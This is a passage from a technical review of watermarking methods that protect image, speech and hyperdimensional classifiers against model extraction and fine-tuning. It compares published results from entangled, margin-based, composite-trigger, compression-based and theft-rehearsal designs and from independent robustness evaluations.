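Jia and colleagues measured the loss on several tasks. They compared their own entangled watermark with a baseline network that learned ordinary triggers in the usual way. The simulated thief knew the network's architecture and had all the inputs from its training set. The thief used the marked network to label those inputs and trained a new network on the labels.

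| Task | Watermark success, marked network | Watermark success, extracted copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.98% | 0.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.76% | 8.96% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.67% | 3.55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 75.6% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37% | 8.31% |

These figures are percentage points above the rate for an unmarked network, so a result near zero means the copy behaved like an independent model. For the first three tasks, the copies' ordinary accuracy was within one point of the originals', so the thief got almost all of the model's value with very little of the watermark.

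The two CIFAR results are much weaker evidence because the original networks had barely learned the watermark. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy's rate had a standard deviation of 8.28 points across runs, almost as large as the average, so some copies may have kept a detectable trace of the watermark. Jia and colleagues were also promoting an alternative to this baseline, which is a reason to look for confirmation from researchers with less interest in the baseline's failure.

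The October 2026 experiments in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* tested the same marked models against both fine-tuning and extraction. The team used their own adaptation of Adi and colleagues' method, and their results count against it. They generated 50 artificial triggers from a secret key, gave them random labels, and repeated them until they made up about 1% of the training data. In both attacks, the thief had a fifth of the training data that the owner had not used. In the extraction test, the marked model returned only labels.

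The table gives the results for ordinary neural networks, averaged over three runs. The tasks include recognising spoken letters (ISOLET) and identifying physical activity from smartphone sensors (UCI-HAR). The "matches needed" column gives the number of matches an independent model would reach less than once in a thousand tests.

| Task | Matches needed, out of 50 | Marked network | After fine-tuning | Extracted copy | Copy's agreement with original on ordinary inputs |
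|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 5.3 | 91.6% |
| ISOLET | 8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 93.5% |
| UCI-HAR | 18 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 90.8% |

Fine-tuning did not measurably weaken the watermark. The extracted copies stayed near the chance level of about 5 matches on the first two tasks, 2 on ISOLET and 8 on UCI-HAR. Every extracted copy failed the ownership test in every run, even at a more lenient threshold that up to one in a hundred independent models would pass.

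The team also tested three hyperdimensional classifiers. Such a classifier turns each input into a list of 10,000 numbers, treated as a direction in 10,000-dimensional space. It stores one direction for each class, called a prototype, and picks the class whose prototype is closest to the input's direction.

Two of the three models, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, adjust their prototypes whenever they make a mistake during training, and they learned at least 47 of the 50 triggers on average. The simplest, Vanilla, adds up all the examples of each class in a single pass. The few triggers had little effect on those sums, so Vanilla gave them the intended labels only about as often as chance. The team had to raise the triggers' share of the training data to between 7.5% and 50% before attacking Vanilla, and even then its watermark was fragile.

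AdaptHD and OnlineHD still averaged at least 42 matches after a thief continued their training on ordinary data, even though this turned some prototypes by as much as 24 degrees. The team thinks the triggers' influence stays largely intact because ordinary data moves the prototypes in directions almost at right angles to the triggers. But the extracted copies of all three classifiers failed the ownership test in every run, as the neural networks' copies had.

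When triggers are unlike ordinary data, fine-tuning on ordinary data doesn't disturb the watermark, but ordinary queries don't reveal it either. An owner who picks more unusual triggers to protect against fine-tuning may therefore make the watermark less likely to transfer to an extracted copy.

By late 2025, some researchers treated this failure as settled. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) excluded typical backdoor methods from its comparison of watermarks on the grounds that they do not survive extraction.

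### When some of the watermark gets through

Whether the failure occurs depends on what the thief sends to the model and how much the model reveals. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the added-content triggers of Molloy, Zhang and colleagues under three kinds of extraction. In two of them, the thief sent real photographs from the original model's training set and received only labels in one case and full scores in the other. In the third, the thief had no photographs and used a second network to generate images to send. The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

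| Collection | Real photographs, labels only | Real photographs, full scores | Invented pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0% | 1.1% | 65.1% |

The success rate was 100% for all the marked originals and 0.1% or less for unmarked networks. Against that baseline, the copies trained on labels alone showed no sign of the watermark. On CIFAR-100, copies trained on full scores kept enough of it to make a persuasive case against the thief. It is unclear why this happened on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on the other datasets. The number of scores in each answer can't be the only reason, because Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes.

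The results with invented pictures fit the explanation from the two-input example. Invented pictures do not have to resemble ordinary photographs, so they can reach parts of the input space where the trigger has an effect, and the copy then learns some of the watermark from the answers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures' content, because the thief also sent many more queries with invented pictures: 20 million, against 50,000 real ones for each of the CIFAR collections.

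This kind of extraction also produced less accurate copies on two of the datasets. The copy matched the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10, at about 89%, but reached only 34% against the original's 70% on CIFAR-100, and 12% against 50% on Tiny-ImageNet. A thief who wants a good copy of a complex model therefore has a strong reason to use real data, which also leaves the watermark behind.

Ngo and colleagues also tested extraction, and some of their results are harder to explain. The simulated thief sent the original model the pictures it had been trained on and received only labels. With Adi and colleagues' method on ResNet-18, the copies' success rate was 0% for noise triggers, 1.5% for stamped text, 18% for the unrelated house numbers and 19.5% for the pictures with calculated changes. Retraining on the owner's original data had revived watermarks after fine-tuning, but it did not revive them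 in the extracted copies.

On the vision transformer, the rates for house numbers were much higher. Copies matched 27.5% of the triggers with Adi and colleagues' method, 87.5% with certified training and 96.5% with APP. Certified training and APP were designed to make the watermark withstand changes to the weights, not extraction. Training for this might also make the watermark affect the network's ordinary answers more.

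These figures may not be evidence that the watermark survived extraction. Whenever the marked network labelled one of its training pictures correctly, the thief received the true label, which any accurate model would also have given. Only the network's mistakes could have carried information about the watermark. All 200 triggers also shared the planted label "airplane". A classifier that has never seen a house number may well put most of them in a single class, and if that class were "airplane", an unmarked network would score highly too. Ngo and colleagues give no success rates for unmarked networks on these triggers, so their results don't show whether the watermark survived or the labels matched by chance. Testing the same house numbers on several unmarked transformers would show which it was.

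## Experiments with watermarks built to survive extraction

Since 2020, researchers have tried several ways to make a watermark affect a model's answers to ordinary queries, so that extracted copies inherit it. Some methods train the model to use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary inputs, and some use ordinary pictures as triggers. Others simulate extraction during training or deliberately return some wrong answers. In the designers' own tests, these watermarks reach extracted copies far more often than ordinary triggers do, although some of the highest success rates come from copies too inaccurate to be useful.

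### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues found that a network recognises an ordinary trigger with different neurons from the ones it uses for its main task. Their method, the entangled watermark, trains the network to use the same neurons for both. If the owner adds a white square to a picture of a 1 and labels it "7", the network should represent that picture internally much as it represents a real 7. A thief who copies how the network handles 7s should then copy part of the watermark too.

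Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To measure how thoroughly two groups of points are mixed, Jia and colleagues used the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL). For points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with group labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}$$

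The numerator sums a point's closeness to the other points in its own group, and the denominator sums its closeness to all other points. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance.

Suppose two triggers lie at one spot, two genuine 7s lie together three units away, and $T = 1$. For each point, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is $1 + 2e^{-9}$, or about 1.0002, so the loss is almost zero. If all four points lie at the same spot, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A high loss therefore means the groups are entangled.

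The owner trains the network to make this total small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y) - \kappa \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\big)$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is a standard loss for classification. The second compares the triggers $X_w$ with genuine examples $X_{c_T}$ of the planted class across all $L$ layers, and $Y'$ labels which are which. Because of the minus sign, reducing the total loss increases the entanglement. A larger weight $\kappa$ makes the watermark more robust but the network less accurate.

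The procedure has three steps:

1. The owner calculates how strongly each part of the picture affects the SNNL and places the trigger where the effect is largest.
2. The owner may then adjust the trigger pictures slightly. Some adjustments make a separate, unmarked model less confident that the pictures belong to the planted class, which guards against false positives. Others make the pictures easier to entangle.
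3. The owner trains on several batches of ordinary data with $\kappa = 0$, then on one batch that combines triggers with genuine examples of the planted class and has $\kappa$ above zero. This cycle repeats until training ends.

Jia and colleagues estimate that with the triggers, the network trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

Entangling is harder in residual networks such as ResNet-18, where each block of layers adds its input to its output. A "1" with a square shares few features with a genuine 7, and forcing the network to represent them similarly can make it misclassify ordinary digits. For these networks, Jia and colleagues took their triggers from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier.

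They tested the watermark against the same simulated thief they had used on their ordinary baseline. This thief has the marked network relabel the owner's training inputs. The success rates below are again given in percentage points above those of an unmarked network.

| Task | Marked network | Extracted copy | Standard deviation for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 65.68% | 10.89 |
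| Fashion-MNIST | 87.83% | 58.1% | 12.95 |
| Speech Commands | 96.49% | 41.65% | 22.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 94.24% | 24.63% | 17.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.74% | 18.74% | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.87% | 21.55% | 9.76 |

The copies averaged 38.39%, compared with 5.77% for the ordinary watermark. Jia and colleagues calculated that even the lowest of these averages would let an owner claim the copy with 95% confidence in just under 100 queries. But results varied widely between runs, so some copies would have been much harder to claim. On CIFAR-10, the main problem was that the marked network itself had barely learned the watermark.

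The results also suggest a gap in the reasoning behind the design. The original may use the same neurons for 7s and for the square, but the thief sees only its answers, so a copy trained on them could learn to recognise 7s from features that do not respond to the square. Giving the copy the original's architecture probably makes similar features more likely, but Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *MEA-Defender* that a real thief may not know that architecture.

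Compressing a copy that had the watermark did not easily remove it. When Jia and colleagues deleted the neurons that ordinary data activated least, the watermark's success rate fell below 20% only after the copy's accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. Deleting neurons and then retraining was more effective, but the success rate was still about 20% when accuracy began to suffer. The retraining used answers from the marked model, which themselves contain traces of the watermark.

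### Wider margins around the triggers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, focused on the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. They gave 100 ordinary training images random wrong labels and first trained a CIFAR-10 model on them in the usual way. The model was 93.10% accurate and gave the planted label for all 100 images. A copy extracted from it was 90.60% accurate but gave the planted label for none of the images.

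The model had learned the triggers as isolated exceptions very near the decision boundary. Its answers on the surrounding pictures didn't reflect these exceptions, so the copy returned the true labels for the triggers. Pautov and colleagues cite the same explanation for why trigger sets rarely transfer.

Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model to give the planted label for a whole neighbourhood around each trigger:

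$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_b) + \frac{\lambda}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,\,y') \in D_q} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y'\big)$$

Here $D_b$ is the ordinary data, $D_q$ is the trigger set, $h_\theta$ is the model, and $y'$ is a planted label. Each training step finds the small change $\delta$ to the trigger that most weakens the model's prediction of $y'$, then trains the model to predict $y'$ despite that change. The limit $\epsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ sets the width of the protected neighbourhood, or margin, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the watermark in training.

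A wider margin pushes the boundary away from the trigger, so a copy can place the boundary slightly differently and still assign the trigger to the planted class. Kim and colleagues also found that this training moves the model's internal representation of each trigger closer to those of genuine examples of the planted class. The thief's queries include pictures of that class, and a copy that imitates the model's answers to them tends to treat the trigger the same way.

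In the extraction tests, the thief had all the owner's ordinary training pictures. On CIFAR-10, copies trained on the model's full scores matched 82% of the planted labels, and copies trained on its labels alone matched 51.33%. Copies trained on both the full scores and the true labels matched 72.67%, even though the true labels contradict the watermark.

These rates are strong evidence because each trigger is an ordinary picture with its own random wrong label. An accurate unmarked model would usually give the true label, and a poor model that put everything in one class would match only about a tenth of the planted labels. The copies were also useful, with accuracies of 91% to 93%, higher than the marked model's 87.81%.

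### Triggers made from ordinary pictures

Owners can also build triggers from the same kind of images that a thief uses as queries. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, fused training images from two classes and labelled the result as a third class. They switched off randomly chosen weights during training to spread the watermark through the network. They designed the watermark to withstand fine-tuning and pruning of stolen weights, but their threat model does not include extraction.

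Lv and colleagues designed a similar trigger to survive extraction. In one example, they combined pictures of an airplane and a car by pasting part of one onto the other, and labelled the result "bird". Their training loss has three parts. The first keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, the second plants the watermark, and the third teaches the model to answer "airplane" or "car" when the two are combined in any other way. The third part makes the watermark harder to discover by trying combinations.

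The watermark part contains two aims that pull against each other. One is to answer "bird". The other is to keep the model's output $f(x_{wm})$ for a trigger close to its outputs for the two source classes, $f(x_{s_i})$ and $f(x_{s_j})$:

$$L_{com} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{wm}),\, f(x_{s_i})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{wm}),\, f(x_{s_j})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Lv and colleagues used an algorithm that continually rebalances the competing aims, because fixed weights did not give a good compromise.

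Their argument that the watermark must carry over because its inputs and outputs belong to the main task is only partly right. A thief's queries will include airplanes and cars, but probably no airplane pasted onto a car in the owner's particular way. The copy would then be trained on airplanes and cars separately and would have to generalise to the combination as the original does. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

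Lv and colleagues found that the watermark usually survived extraction. In their experiments, the attackers received the original model's full scores, and they counted a copy as detected if it gave the planted label for more than 30% of at least 1,000 triggers. Copied classifiers gave that label for an average of 82.84% of triggers across image, text and speech tasks. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 84.4% to 97.93%, and the copies' accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. The watermark also carried over to copies of encoders, which turn pictures into features for other models to use. Those copies gave the planted label for an average of 84.36% of triggers.

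Lv and colleagues tested every pairing of three network architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that the watermark was weaker when the copy's architecture differed from the original's, with an average success rate of 64.04%. Changing the images the thief sent to the model mattered less. The success rate was at least 95% with images from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. It fell to 65.44% with a less similar dataset, but that copy was only 22.51% accurate. Mei and colleagues reran the published code and mostly obtained lower success rates than Lv and colleagues had reported.

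In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to four classes. They argue that two classes cover too little of what a classifier has learned, and that cropping discards useful features. They sort the classes into four clusters by how an unmarked model represents them, and choose the class nearest the centre of each cluster. They then shrink one picture from each chosen class to a quarter of its size and join the four into one image. The planted label is the class to which the unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for these composites, which reduces the risk of false positives.

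An additional loss ties the composites to genuine pictures of the planted class. If $f_i$ is the model's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $c_j$ is the average output for class $j$, the loss combines

$$L_{intra} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_i - c_{y_i}\|^2, \qquad L_{inter} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne y_i} \max\big(0,\, m - \|f_i - c_j\|\big)^2$$

The first term pulls every example towards the centre of its own class. The second pushes it away from any other centre closer than the margin $m$. Triggers made up 1% of the training data in the first half of training and 10% in the second.

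The owner then extracts a practice copy of the marked model to help choose the triggers for the ownership test. *DeepTracer* keeps 2,000 composites that work on both the marked model and the practice copy but fail on an unmarked model. This selection made only a small difference to the results, raising success on the stolen model from 94.61% to 98.75% in one CIFAR-10 test.

In the most informative *DeepTracer* test, the thief sent the model CIFAR-10 pictures and received full scores. The copy was 83.49% accurate, close to the original's 85.71%, and gave the planted label for 83.45% of triggers. Copies with other architectures were about as accurate but gave the planted label less often, for 51.65% of triggers with ResNet-18 and 42.3% with DenseNet-161, a much deeper network. Both rates are well above the 20% threshold that Yang and colleagues set.

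When the thief sent other public pictures and received only labels, the watermark success rate was 74.7% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100. The copies were much less accurate than the originals, falling from 86% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 51% to 34% on CIFAR-100. With invented pictures, CIFAR-10 copies showed the watermark at least 97% of the time but were no more than 26% accurate, so the owner would have little reason to pursue them.

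*Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* also relies on pictures that contain features of several classes, which it selects as triggers. It adds a training term that acts on the model's internal features, and it reports much better results against extraction than the methods it is compared with.

### Compression as the trigger

*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the steps behind JPEG compression to create triggers intended to be invisible. The method divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, rounds off the fine detail, and rebuilds the picture. The owner treats 10% of the training pictures this way and gives them all the same planted label.

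During training, the owner also crops, blurs or otherwise alters some of the marked and unmarked pictures. This teaches the model to recognise the watermark after such changes and to ignore the changes themselves. Another loss term pulls the triggers towards genuine examples of the planted class.

*ComMark* reports high success rates on nearly every extracted copy, but many of those copies barely work. On traffic signs, a thief who sent public pictures and received only labels obtained a copy that gave the planted label for every trigger but was only 3.74% accurate. A model that gave the planted label for every picture could produce both results.

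The more accurate copies give stronger evidence that the watermark survives extraction. When the copy was trained using CIFAR-10 images and the marked model's full output scores, the watermark's success rate on it was 98.13%. Yang and colleagues report the copy's accuracy as 77.57% in one comparison and 88.12% in another, and the second figure matches the marked model's accuracy. Changing the copy's architecture lowered the watermark's success rate to between 77% and 93%, though two of those three copies were less than 32% accurate.

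The clearest results come from sound and video, for which *ComMark* uses audio and video compression methods. On Speech Commands, the copy was 80.51% accurate, compared with 83.04% for the marked model, and had a watermark success rate of 90.12%. A copied video classifier was 88.45% accurate and had a success rate of 85.14%. For film reviews, the copy's success rate of 72.7% is less convincing because an unmarked model already scored 48.8% on a task with two possible answers.

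JPEG files are common, so a customer's picture could set off the watermark and cause an image classifier to misclassify it if the picture had been compressed at a similar quality and size to the trigger images. An accuracy test on uncompressed pictures would miss those errors. Accidental triggers might also help the watermark carry over to a stolen copy of the model, since some of the thief's pictures could be among them.

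### Rehearsing the theft

The *T2S* method trains the owner's model against a simulated thief. Mei and colleagues start with a marked model, whose weights are $\theta_T$, and an unmarked practice copy, whose weights are $\theta_S$. The practice copy takes one small training step towards imitating the marked model's scores on ordinary pictures:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda \, \nabla_{\theta_S} \mathcal{L}_{KD}(\theta_T, \theta_S)$$

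$\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ measures the difference between the two models' scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The owner then sends the triggers to the practice copy and calculates its loss on the planted labels, $\mathcal{L}_{WM}$. Because the copy learned from the marked model, calculus shows how a change to $\theta_T$ would have altered that loss. The marked model's weights change accordingly:

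$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu \, \nabla_{\theta_T}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{WM}\big(\theta_S'(\theta_T)\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{utility}(\theta_T)\Big]$$

The utility loss keeps the model accurate on its ordinary task, $\alpha$ is the weight of that loss, and $\mu$ is the step size. Training alternates between the two models for three passes through the data. *T2S* directly trains the model to give ordinary answers that teach the watermark to a model trained on them, whereas the other designs rely on shared features or margins for this.

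For their main CIFAR tests, Mei and colleagues used 500 triggers, equivalent to 1% of the training set. They stamped each with a pattern that captures features of the picture's true class, so unmarked models would be unlikely to give the planted label by accident. On average, they did so less than 1% of the time. The simulated thieves queried the marked model with the owner's training pictures.

| Collection | Marked model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, full scores | Watermark success, full scores | Copy's accuracy, labels only | Watermark success, labels only |
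|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.54% | 86.87% | 99.87% | 82.01% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.02% | 65.27% | 95.42% | 59.49% | 68.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.01% | 48.46% | 93.93% | 36.39% | 90.40% |

These copies are useful and carry a strong watermark even when the thief receives only labels. An earlier method, SSW, also simulated a thief, but used it to adjust the triggers. Its better version reached 72.4% on CIFAR-10 with labels only.

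For the watermark to pass through labels alone, the *T2S* model must label some ordinary pictures differently than an unmarked model does. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only half a percentage point below an unmarked model's, so these pictures are probably few, or are ones the unmarked model gets wrong anyway.

In the main test, the practice copy and the thief's copy had the same architecture and used the same pictures, so Mei and colleagues also tested other architectures and pictures. The watermark's success rate stayed above 94% when the thief sent pictures from other collections. On CIFAR-10, it was 80.53% and 85.2% for copies built as vision transformers. Extracting a second copy from the first also left the watermark almost intact.

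The watermark weakened more when Mei and colleagues distilled the marked models into a smaller network that learned from both the model's scores and the correct labels. The watermark's success rate fell to an average of 73.87% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points, and to 80.67% on CIFAR-100. A thief with plenty of well-labelled data has less need to steal a model, but may get a more accurate copy with a weaker watermark.

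### Falsified answers from the API

The most direct way to get a watermark into a thief's data is to add it to the answers the thief receives. Wen and colleagues describe DAWN, a design by Szyller and colleagues in which an extra component in the API deliberately returns wrong answers to some queries. A copy trained on these answers learns the mistakes. The owner can later use those queries as the trigger set for testing a suspect model.

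DAWN avoids the main difficulty with the other designs because the copy trains on the triggers themselves. However, the falsified answers come from the API component, so someone who steals the model's weights gets a model without the watermark. Lv and colleagues add that DAWN works only for models trained with labels, which leaves out encoders.

Honest customers also receive some of the wrong answers. If an API falsifies one answer in 200, a thief who sends 50,000 queries collects about 250 triggers, while an honest customer loses about half a percentage point of accuracy. That loss might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for reading medical scans.

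The owner must also decide which answers to falsify. If the API chose at random each time, a customer who repeated a query could get two different answers and would know that one was false. The owner can prevent this by computing the choice from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer.

Slightly altered pictures are harder to deal with. If a tiny change to the input triggers a new decision about whether to give a false answer, an attacker can still expose the false answer by comparing responses. The owner could treat similar pictures as the same query, but an honest customer who retook a photograph would then get the same wrong answer again.

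### Thieves who know the method

All these designs depend on secrets, so the results also depend on how much the thief knows. Jia and colleagues tested a thief who knew the trigger and every setting of the entangled watermark except which two classes it connected. The thief guessed the classes and trained the copy to separate them. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a correct one. On MNIST, it fell from 41.62% to 30.14% after a wrong guess and to 0.08% after a correct one.

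A task with ten classes has 90 possible pairs, so guessing the right one could take many attempts. But the test shows that the watermark can be separated from the main task, although the idea of entanglement might suggest otherwise. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knew all the settings could remove it completely.

*DeepTracer* also reports that its watermark survived attacks adapted to its design. In the *T2S* tests, the thief knew that the model had a watermark but not its form. Lv and colleagues rely on the owner keeping secret the source classes, the planted label and the method of combining pictures.

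A thief might also try to block the ownership test by having the copy's API reject unusual inputs. Jia and colleagues tried two standard detectors on Fashion-MNIST. Both caught more than 90% of the entangled triggers, but they also rejected enough ordinary pictures to lower the service's accuracy by 7 to 9 points. The same kinds of detector caught at most 37% of *DeepTracer*'s triggers on the marked models, at settings that rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary pictures. Triggers made from ordinary pictures seem harder to filter out.

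### Results on CIFAR-10

All six watermarks with measured extraction results were tested on CIFAR-10 by their designers. The tests used different networks, attackers and triggers, so the table can't be used to rank the designs, but it does show whether each success rate was measured on a useful copy. The figure for entangled watermarks is again the success rate minus that of an unmarked network.

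| Design | Pictures the thief sent | Answers received | Marked model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Watermark success on copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled, Jia and colleagues | Owner's training set | Labels | 85.4% | 81.8% | 18.7% |
| Margin-based, Kim and colleagues | Owner's training set | Full scores | 87.8% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Margin-based | Owner's training set | Labels only | 87.8% | 91.9% | 51.3% |
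| MEA-Defender, Lv and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Full scores | 81.8% | 81.2–81.7% | 84.4–97.9% |
| DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Full scores | 85.7% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepTracer | Other public pictures | Labels only | 85.6% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| ComMark, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Full scores | 88.1% | 77.6% | 98.1% |
| ComMark | Other public pictures | Labels only | 88.1% | 53.8% | 94.5% |
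| T2S, Mei and colleagues | Owner's training set | Full scores | 89.5% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| T2S | Owner's training set | Labels only | 89.5% | 82.0% | 97.6% |

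## Independent comparisons of many watermarks and many attacks

The results in the last table come from the watermarks' designers, who also chose the attacks. Outside researchers have since tested many watermarks against a shared set of attacks, and in the two largest comparisons every watermark failed against some of the attacks.

### Why a designer's own tests can mislead

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) checked how the designers of 11 trigger-based watermarks had tested them. Six kinds of attack already existed when each design appeared, but the designers of ten had tried at most three of the six, and the designers of one had tried none. Only Jia and colleagues had tried extraction. A watermark can therefore look strong because nobody has yet tried an attack that breaks it.

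Whether a watermark survives an attack also depends on the attack's settings, and designers have little reason to keep searching for settings that defeat their own watermarks. Adi and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely affected a watermark learned from the start of training. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model watermarked with the same kind of abstract triggers, the watermark's success rate fell to 60%. Several other watermarks also failed against attacks that their designers had reported they survived.

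Lukas and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed gave a method for setting the decision threshold, the success rate a watermark must reach to count as surviving. The same 20% success rate could therefore count as survival in one paper and removal in another.

### Eleven watermarks under one protocol

Lukas and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, which covered eleven watermarks. Six were the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, the three designs by Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, the entangled watermark and DAWN. Two more used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. The other three were white-box designs, which store the mark in a network's weights or internal signals.

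The attacks fell into three categories:

- **Input preprocessing:** the thief runs the stolen model unchanged but alters each picture before the model receives it, for example by blurring it.
- **Model modification:** the thief changes the stolen weights, for example by fine-tuning them or deleting some.
- **Extraction:** the thief trains another network on the marked model's answers.

In the model modification attacks, the thief had a third of the training images and the owner had the rest. Extraction needs more data, so for those attacks the thief had the whole training set, without its labels.

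Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it lowered the watermark success rate below a threshold they had measured on unmarked models and left the thief's model at most five percentage points less accurate than the marked one. The accuracy limit matters because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the model.

Most watermarks and attacks have adjustable settings, such as the size of the trigger or the learning rate. To avoid blaming a design for a badly chosen setting, Lukas and colleagues treated the choice as a game. Let $V(d,a)$ be the thief's payoff when the owner uses setting $d$ and the thief uses setting $a$. The payoff is zero if the attack fails, and otherwise it is the accuracy of the thief's model. The owner wants the setting that limits the damage from the thief's best reply:

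$$\min_d \; \max_a \; V(d,a)$$

Suppose an owner can choose between two watermark settings. Against the first, one attack setting fails and another gives the thief a clean model with 93% accuracy. Against the second, both attack settings work, giving clean models with 90% and 91% accuracy. The owner picks the second because the thief can get at most 91% instead of 93%, and the thief then uses the attack setting that reaches 91%. A watermark counts as robust only if the owner has a setting against which every attack setting fails.

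This game favours the thief because it assumes that both sides know every payoff. A real thief does not have the triggers and so cannot measure which attack setting worked. The results therefore show what a well-informed or lucky thief could do, and a cautious owner should still plan for that.

### What removed the watermarks

None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each one lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the drop was three points for the entangled watermark and at most two for the others.

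Input preprocessing often lowered the watermark success rate without bringing it below the threshold. Model modification removed every watermark except the entangled one on ImageNet, although only attacks designed specifically for them removed some. Extraction was the most effective category of attack overall. The table gives the results for six of the designs under three forms of extraction.

| Watermark | New network, same architecture | New network, different architecture | Transfer learning |
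|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (Adi) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Added content (Molloy, Zhang) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Noise (Molloy, Zhang) | Removed | Removed | Removed on CIFAR-10 only |
| Unrelated images (Molloy, Zhang) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Entangled (Jia) | Survived | Removed on CIFAR-10 only | Removed |
| DAWN | Removed on ImageNet only | Removed on ImageNet only | Removed on ImageNet only |

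In the first two columns, the thief starts from random weights. In transfer learning, the thief starts with a network that someone else trained on different pictures, then trains it on the marked model's outputs. This is still extraction, because the public Google network that Lukas and colleagues used had never contained the owner's weights.

The entangled watermark survived plain retraining, as Jia and colleagues had reported, but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark sits in a network's early layers, which detect simple features, and that a network that already has such features is less likely to learn the marked model's versions. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the known weakness of the entangled design, which is that a copy can match the marked model's answers using different internal features.

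No single attack removed every watermark on both datasets. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning removed all eleven on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as surviving it. They also say the only attack that removed DAWN on CIFAR-10 was a different one, which averages the API's answers to several versions of each picture to expose the occasional false answer. They report that transfer learning combined with a second technique removed all eleven on both datasets.

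To remove a watermark by extraction, the thief needed pictures that suited the task. When the thief sent pictures from a different collection and trained a new network on the answers, almost all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to count as successful thefts. Watermarks did better on CIFAR-10 in some cases and on ImageNet in others, so survival on CIFAR-10's small pictures in ten classes is weak evidence of survival on ImageNet's larger pictures in a thousand classes.

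### Whether such a thief needs to steal

Lukas and colleagues also measured how many pictures an extraction attack needs. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, transfer learning needed about 5,000 and training from random weights needed at least 20,000. On ImageNet, a successful attack needed at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million training pictures. Above 250,000 pictures, transfer learning no longer saved any data.

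The transfer learning attack was faster than training a model from scratch. On one graphics processor, training from scratch took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Transfer learning took about 40% of that time on CIFAR-10 and 23 hours on ImageNet. At the cloud prices Lukas and colleagues used, the ImageNet attack cost about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch.

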